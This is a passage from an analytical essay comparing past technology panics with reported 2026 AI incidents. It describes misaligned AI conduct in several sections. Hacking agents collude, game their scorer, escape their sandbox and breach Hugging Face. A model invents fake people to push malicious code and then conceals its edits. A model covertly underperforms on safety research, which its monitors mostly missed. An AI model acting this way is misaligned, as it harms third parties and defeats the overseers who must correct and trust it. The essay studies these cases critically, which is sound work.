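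He was much more cautious than Rosenberg. He admitted that he wasn't sure the theory was true and that it might be hard to disprove, and he told readers who were confident in their reasons that they could sensibly ignore it. He asked only that the community stop and reconsider in January 2028 if the situation still seemed to be growing more dire. He had in mind forecasts such as *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander had helped write, in which AI overtakes humans within a couple of years.

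Several replies to *Consider chilling out in 2028* objected to the date. One commenter said that most people he knew with fairly short forecasts thought 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so a quiet 2028 would be little evidence against them. Another asked why anyone should blame trauma in particular if the predictions did turn out to be distorted. A third suggested instead that expecting the end of the world gives people an excuse to neglect their chores. A fourth thought a catastrophe before 2030 quite plausible but said he wasn't especially frightened. His report doesn't refute the trauma theory, which allows for pain that people don't notice, but that allowance also makes the theory hard to test.

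One reader proposed a way to test Valentine's theory. He argued that dates matter a great deal to people who are emotionally drawn to stories of doom, but much less to people planning how to reduce the risk. If the community talks about dates far more than its plans require, that is some evidence for the theory. It's a good suggestion, though people might also dwell on dates because a short deadline calls for action sooner.

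Valentine said in the discussion that he wasn't attached to trauma as the explanation and was more concerned that ideas might spread according to how much doom they forecast. This is a better candidate for a debunking argument because it doesn't require anyone to have been traumatized. If frightening forecasts spread further than dull ones regardless of accuracy, someone who hears mostly frightening forecasts has learned little about the future and should look for the dull ones before forming a view.

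Valentine also wondered whether the people behind *AI 2027* had honestly expected events to move so fast or had chosen a date that would scare people. One of them answered that he had honestly expected it. Over the previous year, he had pushed his estimate back by about a year, to a 50 percent chance by the end of 2028. Valentine's theory predicts that the forecast will recede by a year every year, but an honest forecaster would also push the date back after a year of disappointing progress. He added that his dates had not moved later between 2020 and 2024, which the theory explains less well. To find out which account is right, someone would have to ask him what evidence changed his mind and then check it.

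## How well did such readings do with earlier technologies?

Some people start with a low estimate of the danger from AI because earlier predictions of disaster failed. James Lewis lists several of these predictions in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In 1964 the *New Republic* announced an age of famine, but obesity became widespread instead. In the early 1970s writers called a world population of 4 billion unsustainable, but the population has since doubled. Lewis also cites peak oil, the energy crisis and several others, and calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong.

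A careful version of his argument would start from three pressures that produce alarms whether or not there is any danger: frightening stories attract bigger audiences than happy ones, companies and commentators profit from the attention, and people who have lost faith in their institutions readily believe that change will end badly. We should therefore expect most alarms to be false, and Lewis's list suggests that they are. That would justify the low starting odds of Cegłowski's outside view, and it is a reasonable use of a culturalist reading.

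Lewis goes further. He writes of the people who warn about AI, "The question is not whether they are right, since they are not," and moves on to why they say it. This is Bulverism, the fallacy of assuming that a view is wrong and then explaining why people hold it. He also concedes that one item on his list, nuclear war, posed a real existential threat. With an exception that large, the list can support a low starting estimate of the risk from AI but not a dismissal of it.

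Scott Alexander replied to arguments like this on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, with a list of dangers that people took too lightly, including tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. He argued that past false alarms are a useful rule of thumb only if needless panics are more common than neglected dangers, and he doubted that anyone had shown this. He also pointed out that his own side makes the same kind of argument. Stuart Russell, for example, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Neither one mistaken dismissal nor one false alarm proves much, so it helps to look at a few cases closely.

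### Radio, comics and violent games

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for maladjusted children, and his work helped to bring in restrictions on comics. The psychologist Amy Orben sees a pattern in such episodes. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, divides it into four stages:

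1. **Panic creation.** A new medium takes up more and more of children's time, and adults connect it with some trouble that already worries them, such as delinquency.
2. **Political outsourcing.** Politicians win headlines by standing up to the industry, and leave it to scientists to find the answers.
3. **Wheel reinvention.** The scientists have no theory to carry over from the last medium, so they start again with the crude question of whether the new one harms children.
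4. **No progress, new panic.** Before they have useful answers, another medium arrives and the worry moves to it.

In the last stage, according to Orben, people stopped worrying about radio, comics and television because they had found something newer to worry about, not because evidence had calmed them. A panic can therefore fade without researchers having refuted it, and anyone who calls radio a false alarm still needs research on radio to support the claim.

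Researchers have studied violent video games extensively. On a cultural reading, adults feared the games because they did not play them, and politicians found games easier to blame than poverty or bad schools. But the worried adults had some evidence. In laboratory experiments, violent games seemed to make players more aggressive, and psychologists had a plausible explanation, which was that repeated exposure to violence makes aggressive thoughts come to mind more easily. In 2015 an American Psychological Association task force reviewed more than 100 studies and linked violent games to aggression, though not to criminal violence, as Time reported.

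Better studies weakened the case against violent video games. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, set out their analysis plan before they began. They asked 1,004 British teenagers what they played, took the violence ratings from official classifications, and asked the teenagers' carers about fights and bullying. They found no link between playing violent games and aggressive behaviour. They also pointed out that scientists had scored the most popular laboratory measure of aggression in more than 155 ways, so earlier researchers could easily have fooled themselves.

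*Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth* (Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson, 2020) combined 28 samples totaling about 21,000 young people followed over time. The correlation between playing violent games and later aggression was 0.059, so the games could account for about a third of 1 percent of the variation in aggression. In the best-designed studies, the correlation was 0.012, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

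Some psychologists still disagree. *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression* cites several kinds of study that found an effect, and argues that some studies will miss it because it is not large. But people who blamed games for mass shootings feared a much larger effect than a correlation of 0.059.

*What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young, as the cultural reading predicted. That fits a fear of the unfamiliar, although people who use a technology may also know more about it.

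Orben does not use her cycle to dismiss new fears. She writes that it is only a matter of time before somebody invents a truly harmful technology. In a later report, described by the University of Cambridge, she and a colleague complain that research moves too slowly to hold technology companies to account.

### The year-2000 bug

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would mistake 2000 for 1900. In the late 1990s people feared that power stations, banks and air-traffic control would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999.

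Scholars and journalists offered cultural readings of the Y2K bug before 2000 arrived. In Christianity Today's *The Coming Secular Apocalypse* (1999), the religion scholar Brenda Brasher called it a "lightning rod" for millennial tensions. Religion News Service's *Y2K* (1999) called it "an irresistible symbol for its age". Another essay in Christianity Today asked why a computer glitch had so excited evangelical Christians. Its author kept that question separate from the size of the risk, expressly declining to calculate the odds of disaster and adding that they might be high. In *Y2K, The Apocalypse, and Evangelical Christianity*, McMinn (2001) later described five ways in which Protestant churches connected the bug with their beliefs about the end times, and the strategies they adopted as a result.

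Engineers, unlike the interpreters, could test systems for the Y2K bug by setting their clocks forward. Martyn Thomas, who led the accounting firm Deloitte's international work on the bug, collected the results in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). He reports that when Chrysler ran this test at an assembly plant, the security system would not let anyone in or out. At a Swedish nuclear plant, the computers shut down the reactor. The food company Kraft had more reassuring results. It checked 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates and only about three of those had a fault.

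The United States spent an estimated $100 billion on the Y2K problem, and very little went wrong at midnight on January 1, 2000. But some failures mattered. Fifteen nuclear reactors shut down in four countries, and a British hospital computer system miscalculated women's ages, giving more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged the spending on Y2K justified in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The Australian economist John Quiggin, who had doubted the threat in print before 2000, thought most of the money was wasted. In *The Y2K scare* (2004), he compared those who prepared with those who did not. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, Eastern European countries did almost nothing, and many small businesses simply waited, yet none of them suffered badly. He also argued that people could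 have known this in advance. One leading consultancy had expected 35 percent of the failures to occur during 1999, so when no critical system had failed by the middle of that year, there was little reason to expect a catastrophe in 2000.

Thomas replies that the latecomers benefited from other people's work. Suppliers had already corrected their products, and automated tools had cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code to a few pennies. The Senate committee added that organisations had little reason to admit their faults. On an official international website, 32 countries reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Quiggin answers that if relying on other people's repairs was good enough for Italy, Australia could have done the same.

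Both men are probably partly right. The fault was real and the repairs prevented many failures, but Quiggin's comparison makes it hard to believe that civilisation would have collapsed without a $100 billion programme. Quiggin also offers a social explanation for the overspending. Managers who ignored the bug risked lawsuits if anything broke, while managers who overspent risked almost nothing, because they could credit the repairs if nothing broke. This fits the heavy spending in English-speaking countries, where such lawsuits are common.

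### Bombs and reactors

The historian Spencer Weart showed in *Nuclear Fear* (1988) that people's ideas about atomic energy were much older than the technology, and drew on stories of alchemists, forbidden knowledge, mad scientists and a world that ends in fire before a golden age. H. G. Wells wrote about "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel, before anyone knew how to make one.

A critic in 1932 could therefore have given an accurate history of the fear of atomic bombs as a myth, and added that physicists knew of no way to build them. Szilard thought of the chain reaction the next year. In 1945 two bombs killed more than 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Szilard later said that reading Wells's novel had helped him understand what a chain reaction would mean.

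People attached many of the same images to nuclear power stations, with much less reason. The worst accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, and United Nations agencies later projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed to radiation. Coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, mostly through air pollution. Weart thought that fear of the bomb had spread to reactors, and he could say so with some confidence because other people had measured the effects of reactors.

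History also doesn't show whether fears of nuclear war were justified. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the world has since gone 77 years without a nuclear exchange. If the risk had been 1 percent every year, the chance of getting through those years would be 0.99 to the 77th power, or about 46 percent. If the risk had been a tenth of that, the chance would be about 93 percent. Because the outcome is only about twice as likely under the lower risk, it is weak evidence for deciding between the two.

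### Climate change as a substitute religion

In a 2003 speech, the novelist Michael Crichton called environmentalism a religion for urban atheists. He said it has an Eden in unspoiled nature, a fall into pollution, a coming judgement day, and a salvation called sustainability. The comparison may well describe some activists. Global warming is troubling, and a historian of apocalyptic ideas told Vision that apocalyptic thinking appeals to people because it offers meaning and neat explanations for troubling events.

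By 2003, however, scientists had been working on the question for over a century. John Tyndall had measured in 1859 that carbon dioxide absorbs heat. Svante Arrhenius had calculated in 1896 how much the Earth would warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled, though his figure was probably too high. Charles Keeling had begun measuring the gas continuously in 1958, and its concentration had risen ever since. Two years before Crichton spoke, the United Nations' climate panel concluded that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years.

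The forecasts have since done well. In 2019 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with what happened. Ten matched the observations, and 14 did once the researchers allowed for differences between assumed and actual emissions. Crichton's story of Eden and judgement would have fitted just as well if all 17 had failed. His reading is more useful for explaining some campaigners' claim that climate change will soon wipe out humanity, because mainstream climate science doesn't predict that.

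### What the well-founded fears had in common

Fears about earlier technologies differed in how much of the path from the mechanism to the feared harm people had measured. Psychologists had a mechanism by which violent games might cause harm, and programmers fully understood the problem with two-digit years, but knowing the mechanism was not enough to establish that the feared harm would follow. Climate scientists, by contrast, measured the carbon dioxide in the air, the heat it absorbs and the rising temperature. Physicists tested an atomic bomb in New Mexico before the air force dropped one on a city.

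With the year-2000 bug, engineers had proved that a wrong date could stop a machine, but the idea that thousands of such failures would bring down an economy was mostly guesswork. Thomas writes that systems turned out to be less tightly connected than people had feared. The expected failure rate also fell. According to the Senate committee, experts early in 1999 expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips to fail, but further tests that year lowered the estimate to 0.001 percent.

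The cultural readings did best at predicting people's behaviour, such as which adults would distrust a new medium, but they did not predict the damage the medium would do. *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats* proposes a sensible use for them, which is to recognise biases and so separate a sound assessment of risk from the cultural assumptions attached to it. It argues that utopian and apocalyptic habits of thought lead people to underestimate catastrophic risks as well as overestimate them.

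### Why the record misleads

Disasters that people prevented can look like false alarms. Religion News Service included holes in the ozone layer in its 1999 list of apocalyptic messages. Governments had by then agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible, and the layer is now recovering, so a historian could mistake the warning for a failed prophecy. The same may be partly true of the famine on Lewis's list, because plant breeders developed wheat and rice that fed many of the people forecasters had expected to starve. But anyone whose prophecy fails can claim that the warning prevented the disaster. Quiggin's comparison of Italy with Australia is a good way to test such claims.

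People also tend to remember a warning as a panic only if it failed. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public. He was right, so people treat his warning as medical history and leave it off lists of technology panics. Some entries on those lists are doubtful. One is the old fear of coffee, which Alexander discusses in reply to someone who had cited it as a silly alarm. Kings had worried that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander points out that people did organise revolutions in them.

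Humanity's survival so far is hard to use as evidence about extinction risk, because if we had died out, nobody would be here to check the record. Some philosophers conclude that our survival is no evidence of how large the past risk was. Others think it is some evidence of safety, since a very dangerous world would probably have no people left by now. The fact that the world has never ended before is therefore weaker reassurance than it sounds. Famines, wars and epidemics don't raise this problem, because they leave survivors who can count the dead.

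### What a fair base rate would need

To find out how often warnings about technology come true, researchers would have to choose the warnings before looking at the outcomes. They could draw a random sample from the newspapers and scientific journals of 1925, 1950 and 1975, and record who gave each warning, how much harm they expected and by when. They would have to exclude fictional threats, such as the zombie apocalypse on Lewis's list, and keep scientists' forecasts separate from headlines. "Global cooling", for example, is often cited as a failed prophecy, but a 2008 survey of climate papers from 1965 to 1979 found only seven that predicted cooling and 44 that predicted warming.

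The researchers would then score each warning, with a separate category for dangers that people acted against. They would also have to count the harms that nobody had warned about, since Alexander's question was whether people worry too much or too little. Even then, the answer would depend on which warnings they grouped together. Fears about children's entertainment might come true much less often than fears about weapons or industrial chemicals. A worry that chatbots will ruin teenagers' manners seems to belong with the fears about children's entertainment, but it is much less clear that a worry about AI agents breaking into servers does.

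A low base rate would not settle what to do, either. Suppose only one alarm in twenty is real. Spending $100 billion to prevent a disaster would then be worthwhile on average if the spending was sure to work and the disaster would cost more than $2 trillion, about a fifth of what the American economy produced in 1999. Even with a perfect count of past alarms, Congress would still have needed an estimate of how much damage the computers could do.

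## What happens when a cultural reading meets a documented incident?

AI developers and government testers can look for problems in advance, as engineers did with the year-2000 bug. In the summer of 2026, several of their tests went badly wrong, and the organisations that ran them published unusually detailed reports. Readers can check other writers' explanations of the events, such as corporate negligence and plain obedience, against those reports.

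### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, whose systems were breached, gave the first public account on 16 July. It wrote in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intrusion had been "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Four days later OpenAI told Hugging Face that the agents were probably its own.

OpenAI had been running a set of 898 hacking exercises called ExploitGym. In each one, an AI agent has to break into software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, with no route to the internet, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. About 95 percent of the agents that took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

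Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software service. Within hours they worked out how to produce the hidden string for any exercise. They wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it, and spent days trying to fool that check. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about the scoring. OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

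These findings contradict the title of Kervin's early commentary, *The AI did exactly what it was told*. The instructions limited each agent to the specified flaw, and the agents discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it. They also recognised in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. They obeyed only in the sense that they kept trying to get a passing score.

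Luccioni and LaCroix, who see fear of AI as a moral panic that companies encourage, make a more serious argument about the incident. They write that talk of autonomous, "rogue" agents recast OpenAI's security failures as "unpredictable behavioural quirks", when people should have examined them under the ordinary rules of corporate responsibility, cybersecurity and product safety. OpenAI's own report contains plenty of evidence that the company failed.

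| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet during training, against the rules | A team noticed some of this activity |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network during a hacking test | Staff traced the alert to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the shared service, after taking control of it | Took the service offline and blocked the known routes |
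| 7–9 July | Found a new route to the internet | Restarted the hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's servers | Noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and made the connection on 20 July |

OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

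An incident can be evidence of both poor security and misaligned behaviour. Both problems need attention, and a company that knew its models might misbehave is more to blame for weak security. OpenAI had reason to know this about its models. They learn partly by trial and error, with a reward for each success, and they sometimes earn the reward without doing the task as intended, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In one training exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. When OpenAI reviewed its training records after the break-in, it found that agents had cheated in this way and probed their surroundings more often as training went on.

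The behaviour was therefore more predictable than Luccioni and LaCroix suggest. It was also linked to the difficulty of the exercises. Of the 898 exercises, 198 (22 percent) have never been solved by any model, but these made up 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved exercise was nearly fifty times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This strengthens Luccioni and LaCroix's case against OpenAI, because the company had rewarded the kind of conduct that its security then failed to contain, and had set its agents exercises that may have been impossible.

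The two accounts conflict over whether poor security is enough to explain what happened. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet using documents it could not open. An ordinary program would have reported an error, but the agent tried to break through the shared service to reach them. This was office work, so OpenAI's request that its agents hack can't fully explain the later attack. When OpenAI blocked the known routes in early July, the agents found another within days. But OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier routes were open, and the model may have learned from this to look for such routes. If so, poor security helped cause the behavior.

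OpenAI later repeated the exercises with the fuller instructions and software controls it uses in its products. In preliminary tests, the tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100, which suggests that the company's choices mattered a great deal. OpenAI's description of the incident as an "outlier scenario" is somewhat self-serving, because the company had chosen the lighter instructions and had seen related behaviour in May.

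Luccioni and LaCroix's account of the facts is their weakest point. In a footnote, they write that OpenAI's agents "accessed the Internet in order to examine datasets hosted on Hugging Face", leaving out the stolen credentials, the 41 servers and the private code. Yet they also discuss events from October 2026, more than a month after OpenAI and METR had published their reports. Someone who relied on the footnote would think there was hardly any behaviour to explain, so it comes close to displacing the evidence. Hugging Face also used the word "autonomous" before it knew whose agents they were, so the word did not begin as an excuse for OpenAI.

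The outside investigation can fairly be criticised for its limited scope. OpenAI and METR agreed to leave out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident, and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the text notes any removal that was important to its conclusions.

The agents were trying to pass a test, a motive unlike those of the machines in most stories about robot uprisings. A reporter for Fortune (2026) nonetheless called a printout of Hugging Face's 23-page post-mortem a "strange, stapled Sci-Fi novel". Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary of the investigation that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and mostly wanted to fool the scoring program. OpenAI describes them as looking for answers to copy, whereas METR thinks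 they were more interested in how the scoring worked. Neither describes the agents as hating humanity or wanting freedom.

The frequency of such behaviour is harder to estimate. METR found that of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. But those agents had already chosen to stay on a board devoted largely to cheating. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and most never appeared on the board, perhaps because they never found it.

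### Fake identities in a British test

AISI, the British government's testing body, found behaviour related to what OpenAI reported, in the same month and in another company's model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. A critic might discount OpenAI's account because the company has products to sell, but AISI doesn't sell AI.

AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. The testers deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence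 of real-world harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The programmer Simon Willison wrote that the attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" given that internet access was on and the filters were off. The best answer to him is that all seven models ran under those conditions, and six of them each attacked real targets in at most one run, so the conditions alone don't explain what Mythos 5 did. Willison might reply that the other models were less capable, which could be true. But then the problem should get worse as models improve, unless their developers also make them better behaved.

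The comparison is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The 19 unsanctioned actions came mainly from one long line of activity by a single agent. That agent also left public notes for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them, so the nine runs were not independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt from AISI led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits, and AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI says that these mistakes don't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly and still went after real targets.

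The agent may also have thought that the people were part of the exercise. If so, its behaviour was closer to an actor firing a prop gun than to an attempted crime. AISI could not settle this in its first report, and its researchers tested the idea by replaying the situation in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but for invalid reasons. In many situations it attacked even though it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, but Mythos 5 was the most prominent case.

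The replays also tested the prop-gun explanation more directly. If the model attacked because it took the people for fictional, telling it that they were real should have made it attack less. In its October account of the experiments, AISI (2026) reports that telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. This counts against the explanation but doesn't settle the matter, because the model may not have believed the statement. The replays were simulations, so its disbelief would have been correct, even if its reasons were bad.

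Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model writes that it is in a simulation. This is a sensible precaution, because a model that can wrongly conclude that a real maintainer is fictional could do the same outside a test and harm the maintainer's project. But an attack on a simulated person is weaker evidence than an attack on a real one, so a report on such tests should count the two separately.

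In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic examines the original runs itself, confirms the figure of 9 runs in 43, and calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Its harsh verdict deserves some extra weight because Anthropic sells Claude models and so had a commercial reason to blame AISI's faulty prompts.

The models in a different set of incidents had a better excuse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and the models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left them online. These models had been told something false by people they had reason to trust, whereas Mythos 5 had to come up with its own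 reasons for thinking its targets were unreal.

Anthropic's search for such cases also shows how much an alarming percentage can depend on its denominator. Its first scan found three incidents in roughly 141,000 test transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, or about one in 47,000. AISI's rate for Mythos 5 was about one in five. The two figures involve different models, tests and definitions of an incident, and Anthropic's first scan later proved incomplete. Neither figure estimates how often a Claude model would attack someone in ordinary use.

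Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Better training should also make the models safer in ordinary use, but awareness of a test would not. Testers could try to tell which explanation is right by building tests that models cannot distinguish from real work, or by comparing runs in which the model says it suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't. The second method is easier but less reliable, since a model can suspect a test without saying so.

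### Worse work on safety research

Unlike the Hugging Face and British investigations, which worked backwards from an accident, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, reports a planned experiment. Staff had noticed that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, sometimes abandoned working solutions or invented obstacles when they asked it to help with safety research. The researchers therefore gave it matched coding tasks and changed the stated purpose. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when they presented the work as safety research, and about 16 percent when they presented it as research to make models more capable.

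The model did over a third less when it believed the work was for safety. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap on the comparison, which is evidence against the possibility that the safety versions were harder in some way the researchers had missed. Harder tasks should have held back the earlier model too, unless it scored too low on both versions for a gap to appear. OpenAI also found that the gap grew during the trial-and-error stage of training, which again suggests that the cause is in the model rather than the tasks.

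OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some safety research sounds sinister out of context, such as teaching one model to evade monitoring in order to build a better monitor. OpenAI says that for many such tasks an open refusal would arguably have been right. On this interpretation, the model resembles a conscientious objector who secretly does the work badly instead of openly refusing it. This is still a serious problem. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and a researcher who doesn't know that the model held back may conclude that a good safety method doesn't work.

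The association does not prove that the doubts caused the drop. Researchers could test this by using harmless safety tasks and unpleasant capabilities tasks to separate a task's purpose from how troubling it sounds. If the model did poor work on every unpleasant task, the word "safety" would explain little of the drop. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, so other explanations remain possible, including the influence of stories about AI in the training data.

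A model that suspects it is being tested could distort this result in either direction. If it thinks the test is of its diligence, it may try harder, and the true gap would then be larger than six percentage points. But it might also take a request to help a model evade monitoring as a test of its ethics, and hold back more than it would if a colleague with an ordinary deadline had asked.

The familiar cultural readings don't fit this case well. In the Frankenstein story the creature turns on its maker out of rage, but here the machine apparently had moral objections to what its makers were doing. A report that a company's new model secretly does bad work would also be odd advertising, though a determined critic could say that it makes the product look good by attributing a conscience to it.

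### Lessons from a chimpanzee

The strongest criticism of this kind of evidence came from inside AISI a year before the incidents. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI *scheming*, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes.

The ape researchers were serious scientists, and their early results were exciting. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan, she signed "water" and "bird", and admirers thought she had invented a compound word. Sceptics pointed out that she might have named the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky and at first believed that Nim was producing sentences. When he studied the films, he found that Nim's teachers had often made a similar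 sign just before Nim did. In 1979 he concluded that Nim had mostly been imitating them to get things he wanted.

Summerfield and colleagues saw the same three weaknesses in research on scheming. Researchers attributed human traits to AI systems too readily, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were looking for. Summerfield and colleagues asked for proper control conditions, a clear account of what would count as scheming, and more care with words that imply beliefs and desires. They also noted that much of the work came from a small, close-knit community whose members already expected dangerous AI and might therefore see it too easily.

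That last remark is a culturalist reading of the scientists themselves, but Summerfield and colleagues used it as a reason for better experiments, not as a finding about AI systems. Terrace also had a social explanation for his mistake, since he and his team had wanted Nim to talk, but he still had to watch the films to discover that Nim couldn't.

The 2026 evidence varies in how well it meets the demand for controls. OpenAI's underperformance study has the best controls, with matched tasks and an earlier model for comparison. AISI's replays also changed one thing at a time and counted attacks. The break-in at Hugging Face was an accident and had no control group. OpenAI's later comparison of instructions helps, but by then the company knew what it was looking for.

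Anecdotes are less of a problem than they were in 2025, because investigators now usually report how many runs went well. A reader learns much more from AISI's count of 10 runs out of 122 than from the story of the fake identities alone. Cueing, one of the faults of the ape studies, is also easier to rule out. In 2024 testers at Apollo Research told models to achieve a goal at all costs before recording how they schemed, which is a bit like a teacher signing to Nim. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face or to invent people on the internet, but they had been assigned to hack something, which makes the May spreadsheet a valuable case.

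Unlike Terrace, METR's three researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI assistants, because the transcripts were so long. The assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR warns that they made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. METR checked what it could by hand, and says the investigation would not have been feasible in the time available without the assistants. Still, its vivid stories about particular agents in the attack deserve less confidence than its count of messages.

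Much of the language in these accounts is still human. METR writes that agents expressed "great excitement" on finding the message board, and quotes one that wrote "OH MY GOD!" Models learn from human writing, where people often exclaim at discoveries, so the words are poor evidence of a feeling. The findings can mostly be stated in plainer terms. An investigator can count how many agents joined an attack after writing that it was out of scope, without deciding whether they were excited. Anthropic's word "dishonesty" is harder to replace, because it implies that the model knew better. The replays partly support that implication, since Mythos 5, when asked, often said that an attack would harm real people. But an answer to a direct question does not show what the model was relying on when it attacked.

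The three incidents are good evidence of misalignment, but they don't establish scheming, which would require a hidden long-term goal. The agents at Hugging Face were pursuing high scores, as OpenAI had trained them to do, by means that OpenAI had sometimes rewarded. Reward hacking explains this fairly well without any secret goal. The same is true of the British case as AISI describes it, where deception "emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task". GPT-6 Astra's underperformance is the closest to scheming because the model hid it, but OpenAI has not shown that the model was working towards a larger goal.

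That evidence is enough to reject the view that these systems gave no cause for worry. It doesn't establish an existential risk, because the agents failed at much of what they tried, a human maintainer stopped the worst of the British attacks, and nobody knows whether training will remove such behaviour from stronger models or only make it harder to see.

Outside researchers would also need to repeat the work, and at present they can't. OpenAI has deactivated the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, which was prudent, but METR's team could not question it even while they were in the building. OpenAI also let them publish only thirty verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning from about 1,300 transcripts. Terrace could correct his own mistake because he could go back to the films, but a sceptic who suspects a similar mistake at Hugging Face will have to ask OpenAI for the rest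 of the transcripts.

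## Can stories about AI change how AI systems behave?

AI models learn from text that includes many stories about scheming machines, and such stories may have contributed to GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research. If stories do have this effect, the way people write about AI partly shapes how AI systems behave, and the history of robot films is useful to engineers. But this is a claim about AI systems, so the films alone can't establish it. To test it, researchers have to train models on different texts and compare how they behave.

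### How a story could become a habit

The first step in building a language model is *pretraining*, in which a program feeds the model a huge collection of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts billions of numbers inside it until it predicts the next word well. The collection includes novels, film summaries and news stories about rogue AI, along with papers in which safety researchers describe how a machine might deceive its makers.

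To predict stories well, a model has to learn how different characters behave. If a ship's computer finds out that the crew plans to switch it off, most readers can guess what comes next, and so can a model after pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *alignment prior* for the resulting mix of good and bad actions that a model draws on when a prompt tells it to act as a certain character, such as an AI assistant.

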